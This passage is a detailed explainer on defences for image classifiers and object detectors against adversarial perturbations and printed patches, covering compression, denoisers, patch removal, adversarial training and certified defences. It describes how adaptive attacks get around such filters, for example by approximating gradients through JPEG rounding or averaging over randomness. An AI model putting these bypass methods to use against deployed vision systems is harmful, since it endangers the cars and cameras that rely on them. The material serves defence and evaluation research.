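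Compression also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In Shin and Song's tests on 1,000 photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.3% at quality 75 and to 60.2% at quality 25. A detector's accuracy would probably fall most on small objects. A distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 24 tall covers only about three blocks, so coarse rounding removes much of the little detail it has.

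Most of the published evidence is about classifiers. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, compare ten earlier surveys of defences, and only one of them covers object detection. (Advai also tried compression on the five detectors in its NCSC-sponsored test.)

### Compression as an alarm

The operator can also run the detector twice, on the original picture and on a compressed copy, and raise an alarm if the outputs differ. A clean picture should give nearly the same output both times, but the outputs should differ if compression erases a perturbation.

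Shin and Song's figures allow a rough estimate of how well an alarm that compares the labels before and after compression would work, although they didn't test one. In one experiment, they made a classifier assign a wrong label of their choice by changing pixel values by at most 9 steps. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of the uncompressed pictures but on only 0.3% after compression at quality 25. The two labels must therefore have differed on at least 98% of the pictures, so the alarm would have caught nearly all of them.

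However, the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 10.5 percentage points at that quality, so at least 10.5% of clean pictures must have changed label, and each would have set off a false alarm. At quality 75, the false alarm rate is at least 4.4%, but the attack survives compression on 25.5% of pictures. At ten pictures a second, a 4.4% rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds.

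With a detector, the operator also has to define what counts as a difference. One rule is to pair boxes that have the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5, then count the unpaired boxes. But if compression lowers the confidence of a pedestrian box from 0.51 to 0.49, a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 drops the box, and this tiny change counts as a disappearance. It is probably better to keep the low-confidence boxes and raise an alarm only when a confidence score changes by more than a chosen amount.

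The operator can choose that amount by running the comparison on many clean pictures from the same camera and seeing how much the scores normally change. For example, a camera might take ten pictures a second, or 864,000 a day, and an attacker might alter 100 of them.

| Change in confidence needed for an alarm | Attacked pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day |
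|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 1% | 90 | about 8,640 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | about 86 |

With the lower threshold, only about one alarm in 97 is real, and the staff would soon ignore the alarms. The higher threshold makes the alarms believable but lets 40 attacked pictures through. The operator could instead require a disagreement in several consecutive pictures. That removes isolated false alarms, but many false alarms will come in runs because neighbouring pictures are so alike.

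A defence that raises an alarm also needs a person to decide how to respond. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, makes this objection to DetectorGuard, which raises an alert when an image classifier and an object detector disagree. Human intervention may be possible in a surveillance centre, but a car at 30 mph travels more than 13 metres every second.

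### Getting a gradient through the rounding

The main objection to both uses of JPEG is that the attacker may know about the filter. In an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind, the attacker treats the filter and the model as a single system and computes a perturbation that works against both together.

Rounding seems to prevent this. In the example above, raising the coefficient from 37 to 37.1 makes no difference because JPEG returns 32 either way. The gradient of the rounding step is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where the output jumps. Back-propagation multiplies the gradients of successive steps, so a zero at the rounding step makes the gradient zero for every pixel.

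Shin and Song got around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they computed the attack:

smooth(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For a coefficient of 37 and a step size of 16, x is 2.3125. True rounding gives 2, and the approximation gives 2.03. The gradient at that point is 3 × 0.3125², or about 0.29, instead of 0, so the attacker can tell which way to change the coefficient. The approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125.

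Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use an even simpler substitute. They run the real filter g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they treat it as if it had changed nothing:

∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the filtered picture g(x)

This works because a usable filter has to return a picture very similar to the original, or the model f would lose accuracy on clean pictures. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough when the attacker takes many steps.

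Guo and colleagues tested five kinds of filter, including JPEG, and reported that the best of them kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues later bypassed all five. They reduced accuracy with the strongest filter to 0%, using the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

The table shows how often Shin and Song made the classifier assign the label they wanted, again with changes of at most 9 steps.

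| Picture given to the classifier | Attack that ignores JPEG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 25.5% | 96.3% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.8% | 93.4% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.3% | 82.9% |

The adaptive attack combined gradients from four versions of the system, one without JPEG compression and one for each of the three quality levels. An attack computed for quality 75 alone succeeded on 94.6% of pictures at that level but on 0.7% at quality 25. Keeping the quality setting secret would therefore stop an attacker who targeted a single wrong level, but not one who targeted all the levels.

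An alarm that compares the labels before and after compression doesn't solve the problem either. The adaptive attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.5% of uncompressed pictures and on 82.9% of those compressed at quality 25. At least 81.4% of the pictures must therefore have received the same wrong label both times, and the alarm would have missed them. The unaware attack would have set it off almost every time.

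Later substitutes copy JPEG more closely. Shin and Song's version leaves out some of the real program's limits and rounding, and these omissions matter most at low quality. The version in *Differentiable JPEG* (2024) is closer to real JPEG than the best earlier one by 3.47 decibels on average, which means less than half the mean squared error. At strong compression the improvement reaches 9.51 decibels, which cuts the error to about a ninth.

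Attackers often have to make perturbations that survive JPEG compression, even when nobody has installed it as a defence. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, point out that almost every web application compresses images. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes the same problem for perturbations added to personal photographs to stop people from making deepfakes with them. Its method applies JPEG's rounding on the forward pass and ignores it on the backward pass. The optimisation then moves the perturbation from the fine detail that JPEG discards to the low and middle frequencies that it keeps.

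### Why tests against unaware attackers mislead

A perturbation computed without the filter is designed for a system that the operator isn't using. If it fails, that shows only that the filter stops this perturbation, and others within the same budget may still work. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

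In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put several compression programs in front of a classifier and attacked each setup with and without knowledge of the filter. Each attack ran for ten iterations and could change pixel values by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Filter | Accuracy on clean pictures | Unaware attacker | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
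| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, set for high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

Hyperprior and CRDR are neural networks trained to compress images. Anyone who tested JPEG only against an attacker unaware of the compression would conclude that the attack lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. An adaptive attack on JPEG with 400 iterations instead of ten reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

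The attacker also has to adapt competently. When Räber and colleagues attacked using Hyperprior's own gradients, the classifier was still 78.8% accurate, as if the filter were a perfect defence. Replacing those gradients with random numbers gave nearly the same result, so the gradients had contained no useful information. An attack using gradients from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior cut accuracy to 1.0%.

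Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The two that held up used adversarial training, which changes the model instead of the picture.

One of the broken defences resized each picture at random and added a random border, so that the attacker couldn't predict the exact image the model would receive. Its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions, as attackers do when they train a printed patch, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

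Their paper also lists signs that a test is misleading. A single-step attack may do better than a repeated one, or a black-box attack may do better than a white-box attack, which should be at least as strong. An attack may also fail on some pictures even when the attacker can change pixels without limit and so could replace the whole picture.

### Evidence that some filters help

Under an adaptive attack, a classifier keeps much more of its accuracy with CRDR than with JPEG. When CRDR rebuilds a picture, it generates a plausible texture for a tree's leaves instead of storing the exact one. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes it harder to attack, because the invented detail obscures the perturbation and the rebuilt picture still resembles the classifier's training data. After 400 iterations, accuracy was 7.7% with CRDR set for low realism and 19.2% with it set for high realism.

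The high-realism figure had almost stopped falling by then (it was 20.8% after 100 iterations), which suggests that the remaining resistance is real. But a classifier that is wrong four times out of five isn't much use, and doubling the permitted change to 8 steps reduced accuracy to 6.5%. CRDR also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that already had adversarial training.

JPEG compression worked better in *DRIFT* (2026), which describes a patch attack on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. At quality 50, the attack prevented 2% of the robot's usual successes, and an adaptive attack prevented only 28.7%. Milder compression was far less effective. At quality 75 or higher, the attack still prevented 75% to 100% of the usual successes on two of the groups of tasks.

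These results differ from Shin and Song's partly because the attacks and tasks differ. The 28.7% comes from one adaptive method, and a better one might do more damage. JPEG compression takes little computation and can stop an attacker who copied a published pattern or computed one without allowing for compression. An operator can reasonably rely on it for that, but not for protection from someone who has studied the system. Even an attacker without access to the target can allow for compression by applying JPEG to the surrogate model's input when computing the pattern.

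### Learned denoisers

A denoiser is a network meant to remove perturbations from a picture. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an autoencoder as a denoiser with YOLOv5 on 999 COCO pictures of vehicles. An autoencoder converts a picture into an internal code and rebuilds the picture from it. The researchers perturbed the pictures with Perlin noise, a pattern that graphics programs use to draw natural textures, then passed them through the autoencoder.

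| Pictures | mAP (average over IoU thresholds) | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With noise, then denoised | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

Song and colleagues report a recovery of 3.7%, which is the denoised score's gain relative to the score under attack. The attack had lowered the detector's score by 0.125, and the autoencoder restored 0.006 of that, or about 5%. It restored about 14% of the loss at the looser IoU threshold but slightly lowered the score further at the stricter one, probably because it blurred the edges that a detector needs to place a box accurately.

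The design may explain much of this. Song and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to reproduce clean pictures, not to remove noise. Its internal code is also larger than the picture. A picture of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000 colour values, while the code has 200 × 200 × 32, or 1,280,000 numbers, so the network has room to copy the noise too. The researchers suggest trying a deeper network.

More importantly, the experiment uses Perlin noise, which is a weaker test than the attacks in TOG or AFOG because it doesn't use the detector's gradients. The study also doesn't test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder, or report a score for clean pictures that have passed through it, which would show how much the filter hurts detection when there is no attack. Athalye and colleagues circumvented both filters with rounding and filters with randomness seven years before Song and colleagues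 described them as difficult to circumvent. An autoencoder is even easier to circumvent, because it is an ordinary neural network and the attacker can back-propagate through it.

Stronger denoisers have also failed against adaptive attacks. PixelDefend used a generative model to find a more probable picture close to the one it received, and its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack on a set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%. On handwritten digits, their attack succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds a picture with a generative network. But they also found misleading digits that the generative network could produce itself, so even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return them unchanged.

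Newer denoisers use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. In the comparison by Räber and colleagues, the best diffusion denoiser kept 42.2% accuracy under an attack that left CRDR with 35.9%. However, it took more than an hour to clean 100 pictures on one graphics card, which is too slow for live video on similar hardware. CRDR cleaned all 100 in 1.5 seconds.

### Finding a patch and cutting it out

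Compression is a poor defence against many printed patches, because the smoothness term in their training loss favours broad areas of colour. An 8-by-8 block inside such an area is nearly uniform, and JPEG preserves its tone well. Defences designed for patches therefore try to find and remove them.

Mu describes Local Gradient Smoothing, which smooths areas of fine, noisy detail because patches concentrate such detail in one place. Jedi (2023) finds areas of high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually irregular, and fills them in from their surroundings. PAD (2024) locates areas that have little connection with the rest of the scene and differ from it in image quality.

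*Segment and Complete* (2021) trains a network to mark every pixel it classifies as part of an adversarial patch. The training includes attacks on the network itself. An attacker may still leave holes in the marked area, so a second step completes the shape before removing the patch from the image.

This step is guaranteed to remove the whole patch if the marked area differs from the true one by no more than a set number of pixels. Suppose the limit is 500 pixels and the patch measures 100 by 100. If the network marks 9,700 of the patch's 10,000 pixels and wrongly marks 100 outside it, it has made 400 errors and the guarantee holds. The guarantee does not apply if the network misses the patch entirely, because that counts as 10,000 errors.

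According to the paper, the defence resists strong adaptive attacks, works on patch shapes that it wasn't trained on and doesn't reduce performance on clean pictures. The defence's own designers created those adaptive attacks. Räber and colleagues think researchers in this field often don't try seriously enough to break their own defences, so an independent attack would be more convincing.

Removing the patch doesn't restore what was behind it. If a person holds a printed sheet in front of their chest, the detector has to recognise them from their head, arms and legs. This is often possible, since many training pictures show people partly hidden, but a patch that covers most of a small object leaves little to recognise. The patch finder can also mistake irregular detail in clean pictures, such as foliage, posters and patterned shirts, for a patch. If the filter then blanks out a real road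 sign, the detector will miss the sign even though there was no attack.

Natural-looking patches are the most likely to escape filtering. Winter and colleagues describe two methods of making them. Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch uses a generative network to produce inconspicuous patterns, and AdvART requires the patch to resemble a meaningful picture. Neither needs the dense noise that Local Gradient Smoothing and Jedi detect. PAD might still flag such a picture as out of place in the scene, but a picture on a T-shirt is ordinary. Adversarial Semantic Contours, another attack in their survey, changes only a few pixels along an object's outline, so there is no compact area to cut out.

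An attacker who knows which finder the operator uses can also add a term to the patch's training loss that penalizes detection by the finder. The patch then has to fool two networks at once, which is harder, but attackers already solve the same kind of problem when they train a single pattern against several surrogate detectors.

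## Training detectors to resist and proving that they do

A filter is meant to stop perturbations from reaching the detector, but it leaves the detector as fragile as before. Adversarial training changes the detector itself by training it on attacked images, and it was the basis of the two defences that withstood the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only attacks within stated limits.

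### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest loss when an attacker has already done their worst:

min over θ of E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y)]

The inner maximum is the attacker's usual problem, and E is the average over the training pictures. In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

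1. Take a batch of training pictures and attack them with projected gradient descent, using the detector's current weights.
2. Run the attacked pictures through the detector and measure the loss against the correct boxes and labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack the new weights.

The attack has to start again after each adjustment of the weights because a perturbation computed for the old weights may no longer be the most damaging one. This makes training slow, since every step of the attack needs a forward and backward pass. With a ten-step attack, each adjustment takes about eleven times as much computation. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Detection as Regression* that extending adversarial training directly to detectors takes a great deal of computation.

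A shortcut called FreeAT uses each backward pass to adjust both the weights, to lower the loss, and the perturbation, to raise it. It repeats this several times on each batch but goes through the training set proportionally fewer times, so the total work is about the same as in ordinary training.

### What is harder with a detector

Object detectors are trained on at least two losses, one for classification and one for localisation, while classifiers have only one. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the pixel gradients of these two losses and found that they differ in size and often in direction, so brightening a pixel may increase one loss and reduce the other. An attack on the sum of the two losses therefore produces training images that are not the worst case for either.

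Their remedy is to attack each picture twice, once through each loss, and train on the version with the higher total loss. They tested it on SSD with ε = 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale, as throughout this section unless stated otherwise). Ordinary training gave a mAP of 72.1% on clean pictures and 1.5% under an attack on the classification loss. Adversarial training on the summed loss gave 38.7% and 18.3%, and their method gave 48.0% and 29.1%.

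*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports a similar problem. Training on attacks against the total loss worked no better than training on attacks against the classification loss alone, and sometimes worse. Its method also keeps only one of the two attacked versions.

Class imbalance is another difficulty. If a street picture contains nine cars and one bicycle, the cars contribute most of the loss, so the attack mostly targets them and the detector gets little training against attacks on bicycles. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) therefore weights each object's loss according to how many objects of its class are in the picture. It also points out that neither loss has an upper limit, so one can grow large enough during training to far outweigh the other.

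These refinements seem to matter less than their inventors thought. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested them with a stronger attack. Earlier studies had used attack steps of size ε. Starting from a clean picture, such an attack can only leave each colour value at the top, bottom or middle of its permitted range. Li and colleagues took 20 steps of a quarter that size, which also allows values in between.

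Under this attack on the classification loss, SSD scored 19.6% when trained with Zhang and Wang's method, 21.0% with class weights and 20.7% with plain adversarial training on the summed loss. The three versions also scored within about a point of one another on clean images.

A fourth defence gave no protection when retested. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) describes a model with an extra component that classifies pictures as clean or attacked, so that the detector can process the two kinds differently. The paper reported a score of 41.5% under an attack on classification. When Li and colleagues used its published code and weights, kept ε at 8 and changed only the step size, the score fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an ordinary SSD with no defence. They found that the extra component recognised only large perturbations, and that an attack using several small steps got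 past it.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Engineers usually start with a backbone that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. They then train the whole detector on a smaller set of pictures with boxes marked around the objects. The earlier defences applied adversarial training only in that second stage. Li and colleagues argue that it should not begin there, because adversarial training needs a great deal of data and their VOC training set has only 16,551 pictures.

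They instead started from a public backbone that other researchers had trained on attacked ImageNet pictures. They then trained the whole detector with FreeAT, changing the backbone's weights at a tenth of the usual rate to preserve what it had learned. The table gives average precision on VOC for Faster R-CNN, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and ε = 8.

| Training | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation |
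|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The new recipe improves the score under attack and recovers half of the clean accuracy lost with the older method. Some of this improvement comes from a different optimiser and the lower learning rate for the backbone. When Li and colleagues changed only the backbone, the score under the attack on classification rose from 19.0% to 29.0%, about three quarters of the full gain.

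The slower learning rate for the backbone still matters. With the new optimiser and the full rate, the score under attack was 21.2%, hardly better than without a robust backbone. Freezing the backbone and training only the rest of the detector raised it to 30.0%. The second stage of training can evidently erase most of the benefit of a robust backbone if it changes the backbone too quickly.

The parts of a detector other than its backbone make surprisingly little difference to its robustness. Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a DETR variant, on COCO with the same robust ResNet-50 backbone. Under an attack with ε = 4, the detectors scored 25.5%, 25.2% and 27.7%, respectively. With ConvNeXt-T, a newer and more robust backbone of similar size, they scored 32.4%, 31.7% and 32.0%. Perturbations transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between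 detectors that shared only the later stages, which fits the pattern in OSFD's results.

Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through a network's layers, so it is easier to suppress near the start. They therefore redesigned the three detectors, adding layers to the backbone and shrinking the rest. All three became slightly more accurate, with and without an attack, and ran no slower.

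These are among the more trustworthy figures for a defended detector, because the attacker knew everything about the finished model and computed new perturbations against it. Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, a standard and stronger set of attacks on classifiers, because it runs slowly on detectors and is partly specific to classification. The scores are still low, and the best Faster R-CNN on VOC loses more than half of its score to an attack on classification that changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps.

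Detectors remain weakest on small objects. Under attack on COCO, the Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scored 5.6% on small objects and 22.2% on large ones, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

### The price in clean accuracy

Even with the robust backbone, Faster R-CNN gives up 10.7 points on clean pictures. The engineer can reduce this loss by accepting a weaker defence. In FreeAT, the setting that controls this is the number of times training repeats each batch:

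| Repeats per batch | Clean | Attack on classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 31.1% |

Going from four repeats to six makes both scores worse, so more adversarial training isn't always safer.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. As a rough guide, an operator could average the clean score and the score under attack, weighted by the share of pictures that an attacker alters. The robust Faster R-CNN then beats the ordinary one only if that share is above 25%, and few cameras will ever face that many attacks. But attackers choose when to strike, and a detector that fails during a break-in is not much use to a security guard, even if it works the rest of the year. The average also leaves out that the ordinary detector fails almost totally under attack, while the robust one still finds some objects.

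### The CEA training experiments

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues at CEA reported a much better trade-off. They took detectors already trained on COCO and trained them further on attacked images from VOC 2007. To find out which attacks make the best training material, they used the four from their benchmark: OSFD, which distorts internal features; EBAD and CAA, which are designed to cause wrong labels; and Phantom Sponges, which floods NMS with boxes.

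The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in per cent. Each row shows results for a different training set, and each score column after the first shows results for a different test attack. The OSFD and EBAD perturbations come from attacks on YOLOv3.

| Further training on | Clean | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 50 | CAA, ε = 30 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
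| Clean pictures | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

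Training a detector on OSFD raises its score under that attack from 6.6% to 69.1% and lowers its score on clean pictures by only 2.3 points. Training on a weak attack doesn't protect against a strong one. The detector trained on EBAD with ε = 10 scores 70.1% against that attack, but only 39.3% when ε rises to 50 and 36.9% against OSFD.

After training on OSFD alone, the detector scores only 53.5% against EBAD with ε = 50. Replacing a quarter of the training pictures with ones made by that attack raises the score to 64.8% and barely lowers the others. Winter and colleagues think the mixture works because the two attacks have such different aims. The mixture also helped Faster R-CNN, which scored 62.1% against the same attack, compared with 51.5% after training on OSFD alone. But Faster R-CNN lost more accuracy on clean pictures, scoring 74.3% after training on the mixture, compared with 80.4%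 after further training on clean pictures.

They also tried mixing clean pictures with the attacked ones and concluded that attacking the whole training set is better. That is clearly true for CAA. YOLOv3 scored 23.0% against OSFD when a quarter of the pictures were attacked and 53.0% when all of them were. It is less clear for OSFD, where attacking a quarter of the pictures was enough for a score of 64.1%. Clean mAP also moved erratically as the share of OSFD pictures rose from 25% to 100%, falling from 74.1% to 71.8% and then rising to 72.8% and 73.5%. Differences of a point or two in these results may therefore be chance.

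### How far the CEA results reach

Winter and colleagues trained on fixed sets of attacked pictures and didn't search again for the most damaging changes to each picture as the detector's weights changed. A practical reason is the computing time. The OSFD attack takes 44 seconds per picture, so attacking about 5,000 training pictures once takes around 61 hours on one graphics card. Repeating that for each of YOLOv3's 50 rounds of training would take more than four months.

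It is less clear how they produced the test pictures. They don't describe computing new perturbations against each retrained detector. If they reused the perturbations made for the original YOLOv3, the test measures how well the retrained detector resists an attacker who has a copy of the original.

The row for clean pictures suggests that this may have happened. Further training on clean pictures, without any attacks, raised the score under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector's better fit to VOC. But a perturbation made for the old weights would also become less effective as the weights changed, especially if it transfers badly. Scores improved a lot under EBAD and CAA, which transfer badly, but hardly changed under OSFD, which transfers well.

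The gap between the two groups' results supports the same conclusion. After training on OSFD, CEA's Faster R-CNN scored 74.5% on clean pictures and 67.4% under OSFD attacks computed on Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues' trained Faster R-CNN scored 69.7% on clean pictures and 32.2% under perturbations computed on the finished model. The attacks and budgets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it would be surprising if training on a fixed set of pictures gave so much more protection than training that keeps renewing its attacks.

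In the CEA tests, the detector trained only on OSFD showed some resistance to attacks outside its training set, scoring 65.1% against CAA and 73.6% against the weaker EBAD. It barely improved against Phantom Sponges. However, all the test attacks came from the same four families that supplied the training sets, and none was designed to defeat the retrained detector. The results therefore don't show how the detector would fare against a new kind of attack or an adaptive one.

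### A proof for small changes to the whole picture

Testing cannot rule out a better attack, as shown by the defence that fell from 41.5% to 0.7%. A certified defence instead relies on a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

Median smoothing, developed by Chiang and colleagues, works with any detector and needs no retraining. It adds different random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the detector on each copy, and reports the median position of each edge of a box. The median suits this better than the mean because a few copies with a badly misplaced edge can shift the mean a lot but hardly affect the median.

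The proof rests on how much the noise overlaps. The noisy copies of a clean picture form a cloud of possible pictures, and an attack shifts the whole cloud by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the two clouds mostly cover the same pictures, so the detector gives mostly the same answers. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the total change (L2) is at most ε. The attacked median then has to lie between two percentiles of the clean answers:

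lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are the 16th and 84th percentiles when ε equals σ, and about the 0.1th and 99.9th when ε is three times σ, a range usually too wide to be informative.

For example, suppose a box measures 100 by 100 pixels, and for every edge the 16th and 84th percentiles lie within 5 pixels of the median. No attack with a total change of up to σ can then move any edge by more than 5 pixels. In the worst case all four edges move inwards, which leaves a box of 90 by 90 pixels with an IoU of 0.81 with the original. If the original box was exactly right, the attacked one still counts as correct. (The method estimates the percentiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the operator chooses, not with certainty.)

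This guarantee is so narrow because it covers only a limited total change. Noise with σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 is already heavy, at about 64 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker spreads a total change of 0.25 evenly over the 750,000 colour values of a 500-by-500-pixel picture, each value moves by 0.25 / √750,000, or about 0.07 of a step. The attacks in the earlier experiments moved values by up to 8 steps, more than a hundred times as much. Li and colleagues also say that certified methods for detectors work only against very small perturbations.

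More noise would extend the guarantee but also hide detail the detector needs, and detection of small objects would probably worsen first. The method is also slow. With 1,000 copies, a detector that handles 45 pictures a second would need 22 seconds for each picture. That is acceptable for checking a few stored photographs, but not for a moving car.

### Proofs against patches

Median smoothing does little against a printed patch, which changes a small area by a large amount. *DetectorGuard* (2021), the alarm system Mu objected to, was the first general framework with a proof that covers such patches. Its image classifier scans the picture location by location and estimates whether each contains an object. The classifier processes small areas separately, so a small patch can corrupt only some of its results. The system raises an alert if the classifier finds an object where the detector reports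 no box.

No patch within the stated limits can hide an object covered by the proof without setting off an alert, but the guarantee doesn't extend to restoring the missing box. If the classifier misses something that the detector has found, the system keeps the detector's box. The classifier's mistakes therefore lead to few lost detections, which helps explain why the paper reports accuracy on clean pictures close to that of the best detectors. The operator has to run a second network on every picture and deal with false alerts, including any that an attacker sets off on purpose.

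*ObjectSeeker* (2022) tries to recover the object that a patch hides from the detector. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the picture and makes two copies for each line, each with a different side blanked out. It runs an ordinary detector on all the copies and combines the boxes. The defence doesn't require knowing what the patch looks like or where it is, because some of the blanked-out areas will cover it completely.

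If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy contains none of the attacker's pixels. The detector's output on that copy therefore does not depend on what the attacker printed, so an adaptive attacker gains no advantage. To certify an object, the procedure must show that for every possible patch location, at least one mask covers the patch and leaves enough of the object visible for the detector to find it. The detector may find the same object in many copies, so a final step removes duplicates. That step needs its own safeguards, because an attacker could otherwise use a confident false box to delete the true one, as in the attacks on NMS.

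The guarantee depends on where the patch is relative to the object. If the patch is on a poster beside a pedestrian, a mask can cover everything on the poster's side of a vertical line between them and leave the whole person visible. If the pedestrian wears the patch on their chest, every mask that covers the patch also covers part of the person. Blanking out everything below the shoulders leaves the head, and keeping only what is below the patch leaves the legs. If the detector does not recognise a person in any masked copy of the image, the guarantee does not cover that pedestrian.

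More lines allow a closer fit around the patch but slow detection. Ten vertical and ten horizontal lines give 40 masked copies of each picture, so a detector that normally processes 45 pictures a second would process about one.

Both patch defences guarantee only that a patch can't hide an object. They don't rule out false objects or wrong labels, and the guarantee doesn't cover a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture, because a mask would have to cover the whole picture to remove it. The proofs also apply to one object at a time. Certifying an object requires its location, so an operator can work out what share of the objects in a labelled test set has the guarantee, but can't tell whether it applies to the pedestrian now in front of the camera.

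## The NCSC and Advai test of five detectors

On 18 April 2024, the British firm Advai, which specialises in finding weaknesses in AI systems, published an account of its attacks on five open-source object detectors. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored the work and gave it "strategic oversight", while Advai led the technical side. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) describes the test for a general reader.

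### The attack and the proposed defence

Advai took pictures from COCO and changed each pixel by 1% of the range from 0 to 255, or about 2.5 steps. That is less than a third of the maximum change allowed in the TOG and AFOG attacks. Carruthers doesn't specify whether every pixel changed by the full 1% or 1% was an upper limit, which is the more usual meaning.

DETR resisted the attacks best, YOLOv5 did worst and Faster R-CNN was in between. Carruthers adds that the results could differ in other situations, and that users should test a model for their intended purpose.

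A limit this small usually weakens an attack a great deal. The attack by van Lier and colleagues did only about a third as much damage to YOLOv3 with a limit of 4 steps as it did with 8. The clear damage to YOLOv5 at 2.5 steps is therefore notable, even though van Lier and colleagues used one pattern for all pictures and Advai may have fitted its changes to each picture.

Advai then tried JPEG compression in two ways. The first was to compress every picture before detection. Carruthers calls this highly effective at restoring the detectors' performance, even across models that differed widely in vulnerability. The second was to run the detector on both the original and the compressed picture, and reject the picture if the results differed by more than a set threshold. Advai suggests this both for live systems and for cleaning training data.

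Carruthers warns that compression helps only against gradient-based attacks and may do less against a closed-box attacker, who doesn't need the model's gradients. He calls the available protections partial and recommends that organisations regularly red-team their deployed AI systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

### What is missing from the public record

Searches found no technical report or NCSC statement about the test. They found Advai's account only on a staging server, where web developers try out pages before release, so the wording on the live site may differ.

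The text of the account also lacks most of what another team would need to check the results:

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attack algorithm and number of steps | A weak attack can make a fragile detector look robust |
| Names of two detectors, and the exact version of all five | YOLOv5, for example, comes in several sizes |
| Number of pictures | With few pictures, small differences between detectors could be chance |
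| mAP values | The order of the detectors is known, but not the gaps between them |
| JPEG quality | Stronger compression removes more of the attack but also more of the picture |
| Value of the cut-off, and results on clean pictures | The rate of false alarms depends on both |
| Code | Nobody can repeat exactly the same test |

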